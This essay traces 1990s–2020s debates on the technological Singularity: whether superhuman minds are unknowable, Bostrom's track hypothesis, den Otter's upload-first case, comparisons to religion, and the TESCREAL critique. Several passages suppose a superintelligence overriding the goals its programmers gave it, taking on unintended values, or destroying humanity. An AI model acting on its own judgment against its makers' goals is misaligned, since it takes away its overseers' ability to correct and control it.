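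Insects' instincts evolved over millions of years as those with worse instincts died. A frightened hedgehog rolls into a ball, which protects it from a fox but not from a car. People meeting a superintelligence for the first time would also face something their instincts didn't evolve to handle, but they could have thought about it beforehand.

Damien Sullivan argued that people could in principle understand any thought. He relied on a result from the theory of computation that any general-purpose computer can run every program another one can, given enough time and memory. People can carry out a program's steps with pencil and paper, so they seem to be general-purpose too. A Power would then differ from a person only as a fast chip differs from a slow one. It might find our most advanced theorems as obvious as we find the number line. Sullivan thought that a broad-minded person with enough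 time could learn whatever it discovered next, and that belief in Powers with intrinsically incomprehensible thoughts was no more than "religious faith".

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument in December 1996. He imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", a step after which a mind sees at a glance whatever it once had to work out. It would perceive all of human knowledge at once, as people now perceive a whole picture. A Power could then build new thoughts from pieces of that size, which human brains "could only simulate through billions of years of labor". He thought it was practically irrelevant that people could simulate them in principle.

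The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky. Merkle put the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations per second. Someone who did one operation per second by hand would need about 320 million years to follow one second of such a mind's thinking, and might still not understand it. But people rarely learn anything by retracing every step. A student can understand in an afternoon what took a physicist ten years to find, if the physicist explains it well. So how much people could understand of a Power's thoughts might depend on whether the Power wanted to explain them.

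### Limits that hold for any mind

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American election, anyone could see that Bill Clinton would very likely beat Bob Dole, even though nobody could be sure. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no such predictions about a world with a dominant AI, and argued that they could at least rule some things out.

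Some limits come from physics. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is probably impossible for AIs as well as people. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts known since the 1920s, which suggests that people can find more such limits without new physics.

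Other limits come from computer science. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to work out a circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. A description that fits on a page can specify a circuit with more parts than the observable universe has atoms. Computer scientists had proved that ordinary computers can't solve the problem efficiently, but Nielsen incorrectly wrote that they had proved this for quantum computers too.

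Nielsen admitted that such limits are "arguably not so interesting". An AI that can't send signals faster than light could still kill everyone. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about politics or economics after the Singularity, since people can hardly forecast them now.

### How far Vinge gave way

Unknowability drew the most criticism of any claim debated in 1998. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhumans increasingly plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no bigger than a person's. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious too. A superhuman might have a fairly ordinary self that makes the decisions and an enormous unconscious that gives it extraordinarily good intuitions. People could imagine such a creature fairly easily, just as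 they can imagine a president with brilliant advisers.

He also remembered claiming somewhere, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and measure. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

Vinge still leaned intuitively toward the strong claim, but he defended only the milder one, that progress would become qualitatively harder to understand. Hanson told the list on September 7 that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he didn't mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge "for some reason" still liked the word. Five years later Vinge told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and that his basic idea hadn't changed significantly since the early 1980s.

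Hanson had also begged Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for analyzing the world after the Singularity. Vinge didn't, but he answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that it would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was soft.

### No reason to steer

Bostrom explained that if people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they can't foresee how their present actions will affect it, and so have no reason to try to make it turn out well. Vinge's own essay is subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In it, he compares the Singularity to an avalanche that people are about to set off, and says that they are free to choose the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. That freedom is useful only if people can predict, at least roughly, how their choices will affect the outcome.

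Bostrom thought people could predict some features of the world after the Singularity. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent powers competed, forecasters could use economics to predict some of what they did. He also believed that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, so a forecaster could learn a lot by asking who was likely to build it and what they wanted. The future would then follow one of a fairly small number of tracks, each leading to whatever arrangement of matter best satisfied some value. He called this the track hypothesis.

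Even someone who knew the track might not know where it ended. If the superintelligence's makers wanted as much pleasure as possible, it could be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would produce it, and impossible to imagine how it would feel. Bostrom agreed that people might be like goldfish in this respect. They could still prefer one track to another, but they would have to give the superintelligence the values they intended, and he granted that a serious mistake could give it other values.

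Complete unpredictability would also ruin the case for uploading first. Den Otter argued both that people can't predict a Power and that a Power would get rid of them. If nobody can predict how a Power will behave, nobody can say that it will be hostile, or that den Otter would be any safer after becoming one. Whether to go first depended on *c*, the chance that the first successful upload spares everyone else, and if the future is completely unpredictable, no one has grounds for giving *c* one value instead of another. Den Otter needed a particular forecast, that beings with no use for people will put their own plans first. It may be a good forecast, but Vinge's strong claim rules out forecasts of this kind, which Bostrom and Hanson thought possible.

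### Seven molecules per liter

The Extropians' FAQ described the Singularity as a horizon nobody would ever reach. Michael Lorrey agreed, because he thought people who get smarter can also see further ahead. He suspected that to some people on Earth the Extropians were already beyond it. He thought those who fell too many software generations behind would become obsolete, though he expected there to be niches and reservations for them. Kurzweil took a similar view in a 2002 conversation with More about whether the Singularity was a wall or a surge. He thought someone would always understand the latest changes, even if that was a superintelligence.

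This gives people a reason to upload early, whether or not they expect a hostile Power. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon. But he preferred the word "singularity", because a horizon suggests that the same person is still walking toward it. He thought the change from a four-cell embryo to a child, for example, was too large to be called mere enhancement.

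He had told Kelly that a person's essence is like a thimble of indigo dye. As the person grows, the dye goes into a bathtub, and the water is still quite blue. Millions of years later the bathtub is emptied into a swimming pool, where some of the color is still visible. By the end of time, it is as if the thimble had been poured into the Atlantic. If it held a gram of indigo, that would come to about seven molecules per liter. Someone who uploads to see what lies beyond the Singularity may no longer exist, in any sense they now care about, by the time they can see it.

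### "Too awful to accept"

People who knew the idea of the Singularity well were among the first to compare it to religion. In his comment for the 1998 debate, the physicist and novelist David Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". People had long hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, good behavior or mental discipline, he argued, and in the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians looked to their theories, and others to eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies or encryption. Brin wrote that such dreams attracted bright people and often came with contempt for the society around them.

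Brin then said that he too believed a singularity was coming, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity needed a rapid increase in wisdom to survive. That is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen, and his argument closely fits the habit he had just described.

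Vinge applied the point to himself. He suspected he had been drawn to the subject by the hope that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denied having a bias was at least deceiving themselves.

Sandberg had complained that people stop thinking when they reach the idea of the Singularity, and he compared them to believers who end an argument by calling something the will of God. He also thought that people who saw the Singularity as destiny came to feel helpless. In the same year, as SF Encyclopedia records, a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* called it "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is the moment when, according to some Christians, God will carry the saved up to heaven.

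### "Sufficiently atheist for you?"

The mailing list already had a thread called "Singularity-worship" in 1996. A member who signed as Twirlip told Yudkowsky that he had no right to be so sure, since a rising curve can level off. Yudkowsky admitted that his statements had sounded like pure faith, but said that 20 kilobytes of thinking lay behind a remark such as "The Powers will be ethical".

He then argued that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue. A mind that keeps asking what each goal is for will eventually look for one that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. In his view, any Power would ask this automatically, and the answer might override the goals its programmers had built in. The Powers would know if human lives had an objective meaning, and if they had none, he had no ethical objection to the Powers'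 grinding people up for spare atoms. He believed that lives did have meaning, and wrote that this wasn't all faith, "but the rest is unpublished". He ended by asking whether this was "sufficiently atheist for you".

Although the argument doesn't involve a god, its conclusion is that a being will find out what is good and then do it, which is much of what believers hope for from a god. Yudkowsky later rejected that conclusion himself. The 20 kilobytes show that he had reasoned about it at length, but people can also do that when they want a conclusion to be true.

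Yudkowsky's comment for the 1998 debate was even more religious in tone. He called the final stage of the Singularity the "Techno-Rapture" or "Final Dawn", and said that every intelligent race in the cosmos either goes through it or dies out. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" when he read this, and distrusted the comment for that reason. Yudkowsky had described the Singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination that has helped many ideologies win followers whether or not they were true. Vinge added that such a claim is sometimes true, and that people would have to watch what happened.

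Later that month Yudkowsky parodied the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In his parody, the Singularity reveals itself to each expert in the language of that expert's field. Vinge the mathematician finds it self-referential, Hanson the economist expects it to proceed at a knowable pace, and Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, exalts it above all else.

### Waiting to be saved

Max More worried more about how believers would live. In 1998 he wrote that the idea attracted people partly because it contained the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world. Four years later, in the conversation he and Kurzweil published, he complained of people who wanted to live for centuries but apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure aging in time. He called those who left their future to the work of others "Passive Singularitarians". He thought the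 danger was greatest when people gave the Singularity a date and called it inevitable. He found Vinge's remark that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye" dangerously close to a "Future Rapture". St. Paul had used almost the same phrase as Vinge about the resurrection of the dead.

Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, but he suggested that the human longing for salvation might not be irrational. People might have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", in which case it was religion that had hijacked the Singularity. More saw no evidence that anyone had designed people, so he asked who could have given them a longing for that purpose. He thought it was a side effect of wanting to solve problems, because people who can't fix something themselves like to believe in a higher power that can, such as a god, a government or a tax accountant.

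Den Otter was not passive, but his Powers still resemble angry gods, and only the few who joined in time could hope to be saved.

### Pattern and soul

Historians and scholars of religion have since studied the resemblance. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for machines back to medieval monks who hoped the practical arts would restore the perfection Adam had lost. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writers on the end of the world. Both groups felt alienated from the world, expected a perfect one to replace it and hoped to enter it in purified bodies. Moravec's patient, who wakes up in a new body of their chosen style and color, closely fits this description.

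In a 2010 blog post for the journal *The New Atlantis*, the physicist Gubrud argued that the idea of uploading depends on an unstated belief in souls. He quoted the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist who had reached the same conclusion even though he would have loved to be uploaded. A machine that scans a brain and builds another produces a copy, so anyone who says the person has moved has to name something that moved. Moravec called it a pattern and a process, but Gubrud thought these words were just replacements for "soul". He compared uploading to a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll.

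But a pattern doesn't have to be supernatural. Moravec's message "I am not jelly" got from his brain into printed books without a soul to carry it. The two sides disagree about whether a person is enough like a message to be transferred the same way, and calling one answer religious doesn't settle this. When a reader asked why people survive the constant replacement of the proteins in their cells, Gubrud answered that each person is a single body, continuous from birth to death. He has to argue for that claim, just as Moravec has to argue that a person is a pattern.

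### What a believer's hope is worth

The comparison with religion is better evidence about why people believe in the Singularity than about whether it will happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people who long to live forever would believe in the Singularity if it were coming, and 80% would believe in it even if it weren't. Someone who gave it a 50% chance, then learned that one of these people believed in it, should raise the estimate only to 53%. Now suppose that an expert with nothing to gain would have a 60% chance of believing in it if it were coming and a 10% chance if it weren't. Learning that the expert believed in it should raise the same 50% estimate to 86%. The enthusiasts' hopes are therefore a good reason to give their belief very little weight, but not a reason to lower the estimate below 50%. Those hopes also don't affect whether an argument that anyone can check,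 such as Good's, is sound.

How believers respond to a failed prediction also helps show whether their belief is religious. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. When he didn't, many gave up, but some decided that the prophecy had come true in heaven, where nobody could check it. Yudkowsky withdrew his date for the Singularity and announced that his early plans could have killed everyone. Prophets don't usually admit such mistakes. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom edited in 2003, accepted that transhumanism might serve some of the functions of religion, but said that transhumanists relied on science and human effort instead of the supernatural, which is a real difference as long as they notice when the effort isn't working.

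### TESCREAL

The best-known recent critique, a 2024 article in *First Monday* by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is more about who is trying to build the Singularity than whether it will happen. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want to spread intelligence through space, effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of utopia, inherited much of their thinking from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build AI with general abilities. They also argue that promises of paradise distract from the harm AI companies do to people now.

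Some of this history is accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. The founders of the AI company DeepMind met their early investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped start. It is harder to show that the ideas caused the race to build machines that can do most work, since companies also have commercial reasons to build them.

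James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when the acronym was already circulating, that the critique resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the many transhumanists on the left. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that it lumped together people who disagree about almost everything important. The Extropians, for example, wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas eugenicists had governments sterilize people by force. Den Otter fits the acronym worst of all, since he offered no utopia and cared about the distant future mainly because he hoped to live in it. Yudkowsky, who belongs under several of the letters, now wants an international ban on the superintelligence that the movements are supposed to be racing to build. Gebru and Torres can answer that people who fear an all-powerful AI and people who long for one share the same exaggerated belief in it. But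 whether that belief is exaggerated depends on what AI can do, which the history of the movements can't show.
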